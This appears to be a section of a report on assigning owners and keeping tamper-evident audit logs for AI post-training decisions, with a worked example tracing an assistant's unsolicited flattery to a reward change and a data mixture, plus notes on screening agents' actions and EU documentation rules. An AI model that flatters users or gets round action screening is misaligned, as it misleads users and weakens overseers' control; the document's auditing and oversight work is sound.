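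*Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, says that answerability depends on "a human chain of responsibility". An auditor needs that chain to include names as well as job titles, because the person who has the duty today may not be the one to interview about something that happened in March.

### Committees, emergencies and inherited settings

A committee can approve a decision, but one member should own it. If the members can't agree on an owner, the chair should take that role. The record should list who attended, how each person voted and the exact text or file they voted on. Approving a whole document, as happened with Meta's chatbot standards, doesn't show who accepted which passage.

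In an emergency, someone has to be able to change a system prompt at any hour without waiting for a committee. Our developer could let the engineer on call make the edit alone, provided that the software logs it immediately, a second person reviews it within a day, and it expires after three days unless the usual approver adopts it. The later approval should carry its own date, because backdating it would hide the hours when nobody had checked the edit. The developer should also keep a list of who may make emergency edits, so that an auditor can check a claim like xAI's that an edit was "unauthorized".

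Waivers let a team skip a required check. Suppose assistant 4.2 is ready to launch but the flattery test isn't ready. The waiver should name the missing test, the model version it covers, the person who accepted the risk and its end date. Auditors should count renewals, because a two-week waiver that staff have renewed six times has become a standing policy without anyone approving such a policy.

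When an owner leaves, the developer should list all her decisions that are still in force and have her successor accept or reverse each one. Until there is a successor, her manager owns them. The former owner is still the best person to ask about her reasons, but she may be hard to reach or unwilling to talk, so owners should write down their reasons when they make each decision.

Some settings were never deliberately chosen. For example, an engineer might copy the drift penalty from an old configuration file, where it was the software's default. The owner of the training run should own every setting in it, and the record should mark the inherited ones as "not reviewed", so that an auditor doesn't waste time looking for a reason.

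Omissions are harder to log, since nobody can list everything that a rater guideline fails to mention. But once staff notice a behavior, leaving it alone is a decision that can be logged. OpenAI's staff measured the increase in mentions of goblins after GPT-5.1 and were not much alarmed. A one-line entry would have shown who judged the increase harmless and on what evidence.

### Recording a launch and the objections to it

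Launch review needs the fullest record because someone has to weigh conflicting evidence there. OpenAI did so when it released its GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. At our developer, two testers found the new warmth cloying, and the launch manager overruled them. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of assistant 4.2, prompt template 31 and the launch configuration |
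| Scope | 5% of users for a week, then everyone |
| Evidence in favor | Users preferred 4.2 in 54% of 20,000 comparisons |
| Evidence against | Two of nine testers objected |
| Not tested | Flattery; waiver ends in two weeks |
| Dissent | "It praised a business plan that I had written to be bad." Tester's own words, May 6 |
| Reply to dissent | "The testers read 40 conversations. The user tests are much larger." Launch manager, May 7 |
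| Condition for reversal | More than 10% of sampled answers overpraise the user's work |
| Approver | Head of product |
| Owner | Launch manager |

Dissenters should write their objections themselves, before the decision, and nobody else should be able to edit them. If the launch manager summarized them instead, "It praised a business plan that I had written to be bad" could easily become "some concerns about tone".

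The reply has to address the objection, and this one doesn't. People tend to like flattery, so 20,000 user preferences are poor evidence that an assistant isn't flattering them. The launch manager may not have noticed this in May, but an auditor who reads the objection and reply together probably will. The condition for reversal also helps the auditor. When staff later found flattery in 9% of test answers, that was just below the level at which the launch manager had agreed to act, and nobody could change that level afterwards without leaving a second entry in the log.

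An empty dissent field could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody asked, so each tester should have to choose between "I object" and "I do not object".

English courts review the decisions of public bodies in much the same way. According to Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, the courts examine whether the process was right, including whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and seldom judge the outcome itself. A launch record lets an auditor check the process without having to decide how warm an assistant should be.

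### When an AI agent makes the choice

AI agents now do a substantial part of the work that these records describe. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Yang Chen's Chinese news report, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, explains that it uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which "leads" means the AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. The share had been below 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

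An agent's share of the work can differ from its share of the decisions. It might write all the code for a training run while a person chooses every setting, or write very little code but choose the reward weights. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry that AI will come to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. We can't tell from the 26% figure how far this has already happened.

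There are also too many decisions for people to approve each one. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or a little over 21,000. This screening may stop dangerous actions, but it doesn't assign an owner to the actions it allows. Even if only one decision in 10,000 affected how a model behaves, people would have to approve 100,000 each month. A hundred approvers would each have to handle 50 every working day.

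Developers therefore need a rule that assigns a human owner before the agent starts. There are at least four candidates.

| Possible owner | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever gave the agent its task | Easy to log | May not have foreseen the choice |
| Whoever accepted the result | Had the last chance to stop it | May have read only a summary |
| Whoever set the agent's permissions | Can narrow them | Is remote from any particular decision |
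| Whoever already owns the thing the agent changed | Is the same person as for human changes | May not know that the agent changed it |

The existing owner is probably the best default. An auditor usually starts with a changed reward weight or dataset, and this rule leads to the same person whether an engineer or an agent changed it. The owner may not know about a change, but the software can notify them of each one. The record should also name the other three people, because any of them may have made the mistake.

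Owners can keep the number of notices manageable by approving a range of values in advance. Our research lead could let an agent set the warmth weight between 0.15 and 0.25, and would be responsible for any value it chose. If the agent tried a value outside that range, such as 0.26, the software would pause and send the lead a request for approval.

Some people will approve decisions without really reviewing them. In English administrative law, Cobbe and colleagues explain, a nominated decision-maker may take advice but cannot delegate a decision entirely. This distinction is useful for agents too, though they don't propose holding private companies to the standards of public bodies. A research lead who approves forty training recipes in a minute has delegated the decision, even if the form shows the lead's approval. The record should include what the approver had on screen and for how long.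 It should also keep the trial results that the agent compared, since an agent's written explanation is only more model output and may not reflect why it chose one recipe over another.

Agents also pass tasks to other agents. *SA-8(22)*, a US government security control that myctrl.tools' *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability* reproduces, calls for systems that can trace an action to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". For our developer, this means that every sub-agent's entries should identify the agent that gave it the task, and so on up the chain, until the auditor reaches a person to question rather than just "agent 17204".

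Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

### From traceability to an audit trail

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), written before language models became common products, argues that tracing a system requires establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behavior. Kroll drew requirements for software from AI principles and policy documents around the world and found gaps in the tools available to meet them. By this standard, a record of every change to a reward configuration is not enough unless it includes the reward's purpose.

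Cobbe and colleagues call their approach reviewability. They study automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant credit or welfare, and want records of every stage, from the decision to commission a system to investigations into it. They call it "unwitting opacity" when staff don't think to record the organizational side of their work. Our developer's launch meeting would be a typical case, since nobody writes down the discussion, even though they aren't hiding it.

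They also warn that incomplete records can mislead investigators about where a problem lies. If a developer logs every reward weight but no rater guidelines, people investigating a model's flattery will tend to trace it to a reward weight, even if the guidelines caused it. But a reviewer can get lost in a log that records everything. Their test is whether information is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who must judge it.

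In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues turned these ideas into a software design for language models with three layers.

The **capture** layer produces the entries. Small programs called emitters attach to the tools that developers already use and log an event when, for example, a training run starts, an evaluation finishes or a new version goes live. People add three kinds of entry by hand. An approval authorizes something, such as a dataset or a launch. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, with limits on its duration or scope. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for instance that an evaluation is complete or that a license covers the data. Each of these three lists an owner, a reason or statement, the models or datasets it applies to, any conditions and links to the evidence.

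The **store** layer keeps all events in one sequence. Software can add entries, but nobody should change existing ones. The **use** layer lets auditors verify the sequence, filter it by model or date, compare two versions and export a set of entries. The developer can also log those exports to show who inspected what.

Every event shares a short list of fields. For our developer's launch approval, they might read as follows.

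| Field | Launch approval |
|---|---|
| event_id | 20418 |
| timestamp | May 7, 16:20 UTC |
| system | Launch review |
| actor | Head of product |
| event_type | Approval |
| model_id | assistant-4.2 |
| dataset_id | None |
| deployment_id | chat-app-may |
| details | Owner, reason, dissent, conditions, links to tests |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | Link this entry to the one before it |
| sig (optional) | Signature of whoever wrote the entry |

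A developer would need to extend this list for post-training. It has no field for a rater guideline or a reward signal, and its single "actor" field could name any of the four people involved in a decision. All of that can go in "details", but auditors will find it much easier to search in separate fields. The design allows this through profiles, which add required fields and rules for a particular sector.

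Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a working prototype in Python. It attaches to a popular training library with a few lines of code, logs requests to a running model, and has a command-line tool that prompts people for an owner and a reason when they approve something. It records events in a plain text file, and a short program checks whether anyone has altered the file. The prototype doesn't handle confidentiality, so a developer with sensitive entries would have to add encryption and access controls.

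This shows that the basic recording takes little work to build, but it doesn't test the system inside a frontier developer, where thousands of agents and engineers would write to the log and some might prefer not to. The paper illustrates the design with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-taking tool, and leaves field experiments to future work. It also states that an audit trail shows the order of events, not their causes.

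### How a hash chain reveals an edit

The prototype protects its file with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to work by hand. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from a fixed value, here 100.

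| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set warmth weight to 20% | 100 × 37 + 20 = 3,720 | 720 |
| 2. Raise warmth weight to 30% | 720 × 37 + 30 = 26,670 | 670 |
| 3. Approve assistant 4.2 | 670 × 37 + 42 = 24,832 | 832 |

Suppose users complain about flattery, and somebody changes the 30 in entry 2 to 25 so the increase looks smaller. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 720 × 37 + 25 = 26,665, which gives a hash of 665. The file still has 670, so the auditor knows something is wrong with entry 2.

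The culprit could replace that hash with 665, but the hash of entry 3 is calculated from it. The auditor would now get 665 × 37 + 42 = 24,647, whose last three digits are 647, where the file has 832. To hide the edit, the culprit would have to recalculate every later hash too. A computer can do this quickly, even for a long log, and the file's hashes, now 720, 665 and 647, would then be consistent. Only someone who had kept a copy of the old final hash, 832, could detect the edit.

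Deleting the newest entries is even easier. Without entry 3, the chain ends at 670 and every remaining calculation is correct. A chain alone therefore can't show that its last entries are missing, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it also confirms that nobody has truncated it. Their optional signatures make it harder for one dishonest employee to rewrite the log, since that employee would need other people's signing keys. The signatures offer less protection against the company itself if it controls all the keys.

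Another weakness of the toy function is that it has only 1,000 possible results, so replacing 30 with 1,030 leaves the hash at 670. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and no one knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

To confirm that an old entry belongs to a chain, an auditor has to work through every entry after it. This is slow for a log with a million entries, and it shows the auditor a lot of material that may be irrelevant to the investigation. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left.

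With eight entries, the developer can prove that entry 3 is in the log by handing over that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a million entries (about 2²⁰) need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A regulator could therefore verify that one launch approval is in the log without seeing any other decision.

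Anyone with the hash of a short entry such as "warmth weight 0.30" could work out the entry by hashing every plausible weight until one matched. To prevent this, each entry needs a long random number added before hashing.

A similarly short proof can show that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

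The developer could still rebuild either structure and present a new hash, so someone outside the company needs a record of the original. The usual solution is to send the latest hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The developer can also publish the hash or give it to its auditor. The hash reveals nothing about the entries, but if the developer later alters an entry, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

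If our developer anchors its log every midnight, an employee who regrets an entry from 10 a.m. has 14 hours to rewrite it. Hourly anchors would cut that to less than an hour. A timestamp proves only that an entry existed by a certain time, so an employee could still write in May that a decision dates from March, but the anchors would show that no such entry existed in March. In a dispute like the one over Claude Code's effort setting, an anchored entry would prove that the company had written down its reasons before anyone complained.

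A hash can't restore a deleted entry, so the developer also has to keep the log for as long as auditors or the law may require.

### Finding decisions that nobody logged

Cryptography protects log entries from later changes, but it doesn't ensure that they are true or complete. A launch manager could record a false reason for a decision, or two researchers could agree on a reward weight informally and may never log it. Auditors need other ways to find false and missing entries.

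An approval can also be genuine but refer to the wrong thing. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software pipeline that released an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, all of which left the tested system's identity blank. The pipeline's checks didn't flag the blanks, and the only identifier that remained was the same for two different releases.

Azarang rates release processes from 0 to 4. At 0 there is no check, and at 1 somebody has to approve. At 2 an automated test has to pass, but its result isn't tied to a particular file. At 3 the result includes the hash of what the developer tested, and at 4 the approval also refers to that hash. If our developer tests "assistant 4.2" by name and the head of product approves "assistant 4.2" by name, the process rates only a 2, because an engineer could change the prompt in between without changing the name.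 It would rate a 4 if the test results and the launch record both included the hashes.

Ordinary tools don't yet make this easy. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for building and running software and AI systems, grading every item twice. By default, none recorded a hash covering the model version together with its instructions, tools and configuration. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 gave such combinations a version number by default. Those numbers help, but products usually refer to a version by a label that staff can later reassign to a different version.

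Having the right tool doesn't guarantee a usable record. Azarang looked at 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for signing records of their releases. Seven published only source code, so outsiders had no finished file to check against the signed record. Of the seven that Azarang could measure, five did everything their configuration declared. These were general software projects, and frontier developers' internal systems may be better or worse.

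The most direct check for gaps is to make deployment depend on the record. Before a release, the software computes the hash of the model, prompt and configuration, looks for an approval with the same hash, and refuses to deploy if it finds none. A profile in the design from Ojewale and colleagues could likewise require an approval event before any deployment event. Our developer's software could also refuse a release unless:

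- every identity field has an entry
- the tests finished before the approver signed
- the owner still works at the company
- all waivers are still in date

Emergency edits have to go ahead, so the software would allow them under the emergency rules and log them as exceptions. A similar check could stop training runs from using unregistered datasets or rewards, long before a launch.

Staff in a hurry can satisfy any of these checks by typing "routine update" in the reason field, so auditors should also compare the log with records that the same people don't control. If the labeling vendor billed for ten batches of comparisons and the log lists only nine, it is missing a batch. Auditors can also compare the log with the computing cluster's list of training jobs, and they can hash the files running on the production servers and look up the hashes in the log.

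None of these comparisons would uncover the lunchtime conversation. To find unlogged decisions like that one, an auditor could ask ten employees to each name a decision they argued about in the past month, then look for those decisions in the log. If four of the ten are missing, the developer has a record-keeping problem that checking hashes would not have revealed, and the auditor can follow up with the employees who named them.

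## Tracing a behavior back to a decision: a worked example

An auditor with a good log can trace a single complaint to an owner. The case in this section is invented, and so are its numbers, except those credited to a named study. In September, a user complains to a developer that when he asked its assistant to convert a recipe to metric units, it began with praise he hadn't requested, "What a wonderful recipe!"

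### Measuring the praise

The auditor first turns the complaint into something she can count. An answer contains unsolicited praise if it compliments the user or their work when the user did not ask for an opinion. Thanks and sympathy don't count. She then runs the same 2,000 saved prompts through the two latest versions, assistants 4.2 and 4.3. One AI grader marks both sets of answers, and two people check 300 of its verdicts. Assistant 4.2 gives unsolicited praise in 4% of its answers and assistant 4.3 in 13%.

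A different definition or test of sycophancy could have sent her to the records of a different training stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the open model Olmo 3 abandons a correct multiple-choice answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also tested how often Olmo 3 gives in to objections, but used math and medical questions, and found that preference tuning raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. In the same paper, agreement with users' opinions rose most in the final reinforcement learning stage, and flattering social advice rose most in supervised fine-tuning.

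Next the auditor dates the rise. The developer gave assistant 4.3 to 10% of users on September 7 and to everyone a week later. In that first week, the share of all answers with unsolicited praise was

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 13% = 4.9%

which is easy to miss on a dashboard. When she splits the answers by the model version logged with each one, she finds 4% and 13% on the same days. If the cause had been outside the model, such as students sharing more homework in September, praise should have risen for both versions.

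### From the release to two changes

The release also came with a new system prompt. The auditor reruns the test on the old and new models, each with the old and new prompts, because a prompt might cause trouble only with the new model. Assistant 4.2 stays at 4% with either prompt and assistant 4.3 stays at 13%, so the cause is in the trained weights. If the prompt had mattered, she could have removed its lines one at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

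She then tests the checkpoints that the developer saved during training. After fine-tuning, the old model was at 4% and the new one at 5%. After reinforcement learning, they were at 4% and 13%. Eight of the nine extra points appeared during reinforcement learning. Checkpoints show when a behavior appeared, but an earlier change may have made it possible, so investigating only the rewards could miss a cause.

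The log lists two changes to training between the versions. The research lead extended the user-approval reward from general chat to all prompts, and the head of training data added 5,000 tutoring conversations to the fine-tuning mixture. The auditor also compares the two versions' configuration files and manifests and finds no unlogged changes.

### Four training runs

To test the two changes, engineers train the model with neither, with each one alone and with both. This is called a factorial design. The rates of unsolicited praise are:

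| | Old mixture | New mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Old reward** | 4% | 5% |
| **New reward** | 6% | 13% |

The reward change alone adds 2 points, and the mixture change alone adds 1. If the effects added up, the released model would be at 4 + 2 + 1 = 7%. It is at 13%, so the remaining 6 points come from an interaction between the two changes. The tutoring data probably taught the model to open with praise slightly more often, so the wider reward, which applied to every kind of prompt, had more praise to reinforce than it did with the old data.

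The interaction makes it hard to say how much each change contributed. Undoing the reward change lowers the released model's praise rate from 13% to 5%, and undoing the mixture change lowers it to 6%. Those falls of 8 and 7 points add up to 15, although the rate rose by only 9. Each team could truthfully say that its own change did very little alone and that reversing the other team's change would nearly solve the problem.

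A Shapley split avoids the double counting by averaging each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be introduced.

| Order | Effect of reward change | Effect of mixture change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward first | 6 − 4 = 2 | 13 − 6 = 7 |
| Mixture first | 13 − 5 = 8 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

The averages add up to the 9 points that need explaining. When there are two changes, the method always divides their interaction equally, which here gives each change 3 points. The equal division is a convention, because no experiment can show that half of a joint effect belongs to one cause. The auditor should therefore report the four measured rates next to the split.

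She also needs enough answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p and q at the 5% significance level, each arm of the experiment needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Telling 4% from 6% takes about 1,860 answers per version, so her 2,000 prompts are enough to test the reward change alone. Telling 4% from 5% would take about 6,740 per version, so she can't yet distinguish the mixture's separate effect from zero. The jump from 4% to 13% is large enough to detect with about 150 answers per version.

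Testing every combination of two changes takes four training runs, but ten changes would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The auditor can use fewer runs by adding each change to the old version and removing each one from the new version, which takes 20 runs plus the two originals. If adding and removing a change give very different results, as with the reward (2 points when added, 8 when removed), the change interacts with something else, and the auditor can test it in pairs with the others.

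### Variation between training runs

Retraining a model can change its behavior even if nobody changes the recipe. Training depends on a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, which they couldn't afford.

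Safety measures can also vary. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. Larger models may be steadier. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that when a 32-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning, its coding scores had a standard deviation of half a point or less across three seeds. But the rate at which its programs failed by exceeding resource limits had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. Our developer therefore has to measure the variation in praise directly.

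Suppose it repeats one run several times and finds a standard deviation of 1 point. By the same reasoning as before, each arm needs about 2 × 7.85 ÷ (effect in points)² runs. That gives 4 runs for the reward's separate effect of 2 points and 16 for the mixture's 1 point. The 6-point interaction is easier to confirm. Its estimate combines four runs, one from each arm, so its standard deviation is √4 = 2 points, and the interaction is three times that. After one run per arm, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the two changes acted together, but not that either would have had an effect alone.

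An average across runs can also hide a risk, because some training examples change the spread of results without necessarily changing the mean, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. A decision might leave most runs at 4% and send an occasional one to 13%, which a single retraining would probably miss.

### Cheaper ways to narrow the search

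Retraining a large model even four times may cost more than an audit can justify. Several cheaper methods look for the responsible data directly.

Text matching is the fastest method. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. It keeps the longest and rarest matches and ranks the documents that contain them by relevance. If the model repeated an odd catchphrase from the tutoring data, OLMoTrace could lead the auditor to that data at once. But "What a wonderful recipe!" consists of common words, so the filter would probably discard it. Small edits also break up a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on longer code passages with renamed variables. Liu and colleagues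 also warn against assuming that a matching document caused the model's answer.

Influence functions try to estimate causes. They predict how a behavior would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining:

influence of example z = ∇f · H⁻¹ · (−∇L(z))

The last term is the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights. H⁻¹ corrects that push for the shape of the training loss around the finished model, and ∇f is the direction that increases the behavior. A large positive result means the example should encourage the behavior. For a large model, researchers have to approximate H.

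*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked such estimates on small models by training them with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Of the ten sentences ranked as most influential, up to 86% contained the pattern in one case and at most 30% in another, although a simple keyword search found the second pattern every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, but the researchers warn that mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

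The rankings may also change with the random seed. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) traced how small models learned arithmetic, using a related method that follows the training steps. Rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated between runs (0.09 at most), but patterns by type of data recurred. The instability of individual rankings matters less to an auditor because people usually decide to include a whole dataset rather than a single example.

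A behavior can also have many redundant sources. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions may miss a group of examples whose effect disappears only when someone removes the whole group. Our 5,000 tutoring conversations could easily be such a group. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found something similar in a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's fine-tuning. About 0.2% of the examples used phrases like "your feelings are valid". Removing the 10% of examples that various methods flagged for this habit reduced it no more than removing a random 10%. They suspect that an earlier training stage had already given the model an assistant's manner, which almost any chat data could bring out.

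Deleting the flagged examples is therefore a poor test of whether a dataset matters. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four models and a different behavior, declining to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples that influence functions had selected, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting the responses in those examples strongly increased or decreased the behavior.

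Filtering out the training data linked to a behavior sometimes reduces it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a safety failure in Olmo 2 by comparing the model's internal activity before and after preference tuning, then searching for training pairs that differed in the same way. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced the failure by 63%. Removing everything written by four of the 20 models that supplied the answers reduced it by 84%. Once the probe existed, ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also found that simple probes for a trait could rank examples about 20 times faster than influence functions, often with comparable results.

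But when Blank and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement, removing 60,000 flagged pairs did not reduce it. They found no overt examples of the behavior in the data. The cause was the choice of which models wrote the answers. For half of the preference data, a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a small, much less sycophantic one wrote all the rejected answers. Training on that half alone produced a sycophantic agreement rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. A manifest could record this choice in one line, but an auditor reading the examples would probably never have found it.

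Another option is a small proxy run, in which engineers make the same change to a much smaller model and see what happens. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 pre-training datasets this way and found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. At very low learning rates, the rankings from small models agreed closely with those from larger ones. However, their largest models had a billion parameters, and they measured how well the models predicted text. A small model may not show an interaction between a reward and tutoring data. Our auditor could use any of these methods to choose which of ten changes to retrain first, but a negative result shouldn't rule out a change.

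### From the cause to the owners

The auditor now opens three decision records. The research lead owns the reward, and its record lists "some flattery in general chat" as a known side effect, with no measurements for other prompts. The head of training data owns the tutoring conversations. She added them because students were giving up on hard problems, and her tests, which used the old reward, found no rise in praise. The launch manager owns the release. His flattery test covered only users who had asked for feedback on their work, so it could not detect unsolicited praise.

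The auditor interviews all three separately, before telling them the results of the training runs, because people who know how a decision turned out may misremember what they expected. She asks what they thought would happen, which alternatives they considered, who objected and whether anyone made agreements that aren't in the log. Suppose the research lead says she asked for a broader test and the launch manager told her there was no time, but the log contains neither the request nor a waiver. Until the auditor finds a dated message supporting this or the launch manager confirms it, she should report it as the research lead's account.

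By now she has evidence about three separate matters: who caused the praise, who foresaw it and who is answerable for it.

| Owner | Part in causing it | Foresight | Answerable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Widened the reward | Knew that it encouraged flattery in general chat | Not measuring that effect on other prompts |
| Head of training data | Added the tutoring data | None on record; her tests found no problem | Explaining and correcting the data |
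| Launch manager | Released the two changes together | None on record | The combination, and the gap in its testing |

The training runs support the second column, but they can't show what anyone knew. OpenAI's goblin reward, for example, caused a habit that nobody intended. Evidence that anyone foresaw the problem has to come from records written before the release. An auditor can also ask what a reasonable check would have found. Here, sending about 150 ordinary requests to each version would have had an 80% chance of revealing the rise, so the launch manager can't plausibly say that the problem was too expensive to detect.

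What people must answer for depends on the role they accepted. The launch manager changed neither the reward nor the data, so the Shapley split gives him no share of the 9 points, but he owns the combination that produced 6 of them. The head of training data has to explain her dataset and help fix it, even if she tested it as carefully as anyone could expect. The trace shows auditors whom to question and gives them much of the material for their questions. Someone with authority over the three owners still has to decide what action to take, if any.

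### When a record is missing

Suppose the tutoring conversations came from a vendor whose contract required the developer to delete them after training. The log still has the file's hash, but the engineers can't recover the conversations from it. They still have the old model (4%) and the released model (13%), and they can test the new reward with the old mixture (6%), but they can't test the new mixture with the old reward.

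Call that unknown rate x. The reward's Shapley share is then

(2 + 13 − x) ÷ 2

If x could be anything from 4% to 13%, the reward's share could be anything from 5.5 points down to 1, and the mixture's from 3.5 up to 8. The auditor can no longer measure the interaction or say which change mattered more. She can still conclude that the release caused the rise and that the reward change alone explains about 2 points of it. If she finds no third change in the log and configuration files, she can attribute the other 7 points to adding the tutoring data to the new reward. The developer can bring praise down to 6% by retraining with the old mixture.

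If nobody recorded who agreed to widen the reward, the auditor can still do all four training runs and use the same arithmetic to show that the reward change contributed to the praise. She can still find the research lead through the list of owners. But she can't tell whether the research lead approved the wider scope, delegated the choice or learned of it from the complaint. She should report the missing approval record as a separate finding and leave open whether anyone foresaw the result, because the gap isn't evidence that they did.

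## What law and documentation standards require

The auditor in the worked example could report that an approval record was missing. Whether the developer broke a rule by not keeping one depends on where it offers its model, how much computing power it used for training and which voluntary codes it has signed.

None of the main laws, codes or standards requires developers to name an owner for each post-training decision. The European Union has the most demanding rules on giving reasons and retaining records. The rules can be compared on five points: whether they cover rater guidelines, specs, data mixtures, reward signals and system prompts; whether the developer must give reasons; whether it must name an owner; who may see the records; and how long the developer must keep them.

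### Design choices under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market, meaning a model that can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the legal text as of July 27, 2026, requires these companies to document the model's training, testing and evaluation results and keep the documentation up to date. On request, they must give it to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

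artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents. Companies must describe their training methods, the key design choices with the rationale and assumptions behind them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". They must also describe their data, including where it came from, how many data points it has and how they selected it.

Suppose our imaginary developer sells its assistant in Europe. The user-approval reward is part of what the model is designed to optimize for, so the developer should describe the reward and explain why it was added. The 8,000 warm conversations belong in the description of the data. The annex doesn't mention rater guidelines, specs or system prompts, though rater guidelines could count as a training method or as part of how the developer selected its data.

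The law's qualifiers give developers a lot of discretion over what to document. Only "key" choices need a rationale, and the amount of detail depends on the model's size and risk. Our developer reversed which of two answers training reinforced by raising the warmth weight from 0.2 to 0.3, yet the research lead might sincerely consider that routine tuning and leave it out. The rationale also doesn't have to identify anyone. For example, "We raised the weight because warmth faded during training" explains the decision without naming its owner.

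The requirements are stricter for models with systemic risk, whose capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. Their providers must also describe any adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning", which makes it hard to argue that the law excludes post-training. Companies that release a model's weights under a free license don't have to write this documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

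### Two hundred words of reasons

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form. In the "Decision rationale" field, companies explain how and why they made their key design choices in training, with a recommended length of 200 words. In another field, they describe the training process in about 400 words. Bristows' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that no field has a recommended length above 400 words and concludes that the form calls for only a concise summary.

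If our developer made 40 significant decisions before a release, 200 words would allow five words for each. It would probably choose a few and write something like this:

"We added a reward for predicted user approval so that the assistant could learn from users' reactions. We expanded the data on upset users because testers found the replies cold."

This description is accurate, and it would help an auditor investigating flattery by showing that the approval reward existed. It would not show the reward's weight, that nobody had measured its side effects, or who had accepted that gap. The developer is free to write more, and the AI Office can request additional information if needed.

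The code is stronger on retention, since companies that sign it must update the form as the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after they placed the model on the market. If our developer releases assistant 5.0 in January 2027 and revises the form in January 2030, it has to keep both versions until January 2037. But this rule covers only the form, not the underlying files, so the developer could keep its sentence about upset users for ten years and delete the conversations after one year. An auditor could then no longer repeat the training.

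Signatories also promise to check the documentation for quality and integrity and to protect it from "unintended alterations". A hash chain with outside timestamps would satisfy this, but a folder with restricted editing rights might too. The wording covers accidental changes more clearly than a manager deliberately rewriting the recorded reason for a decision.

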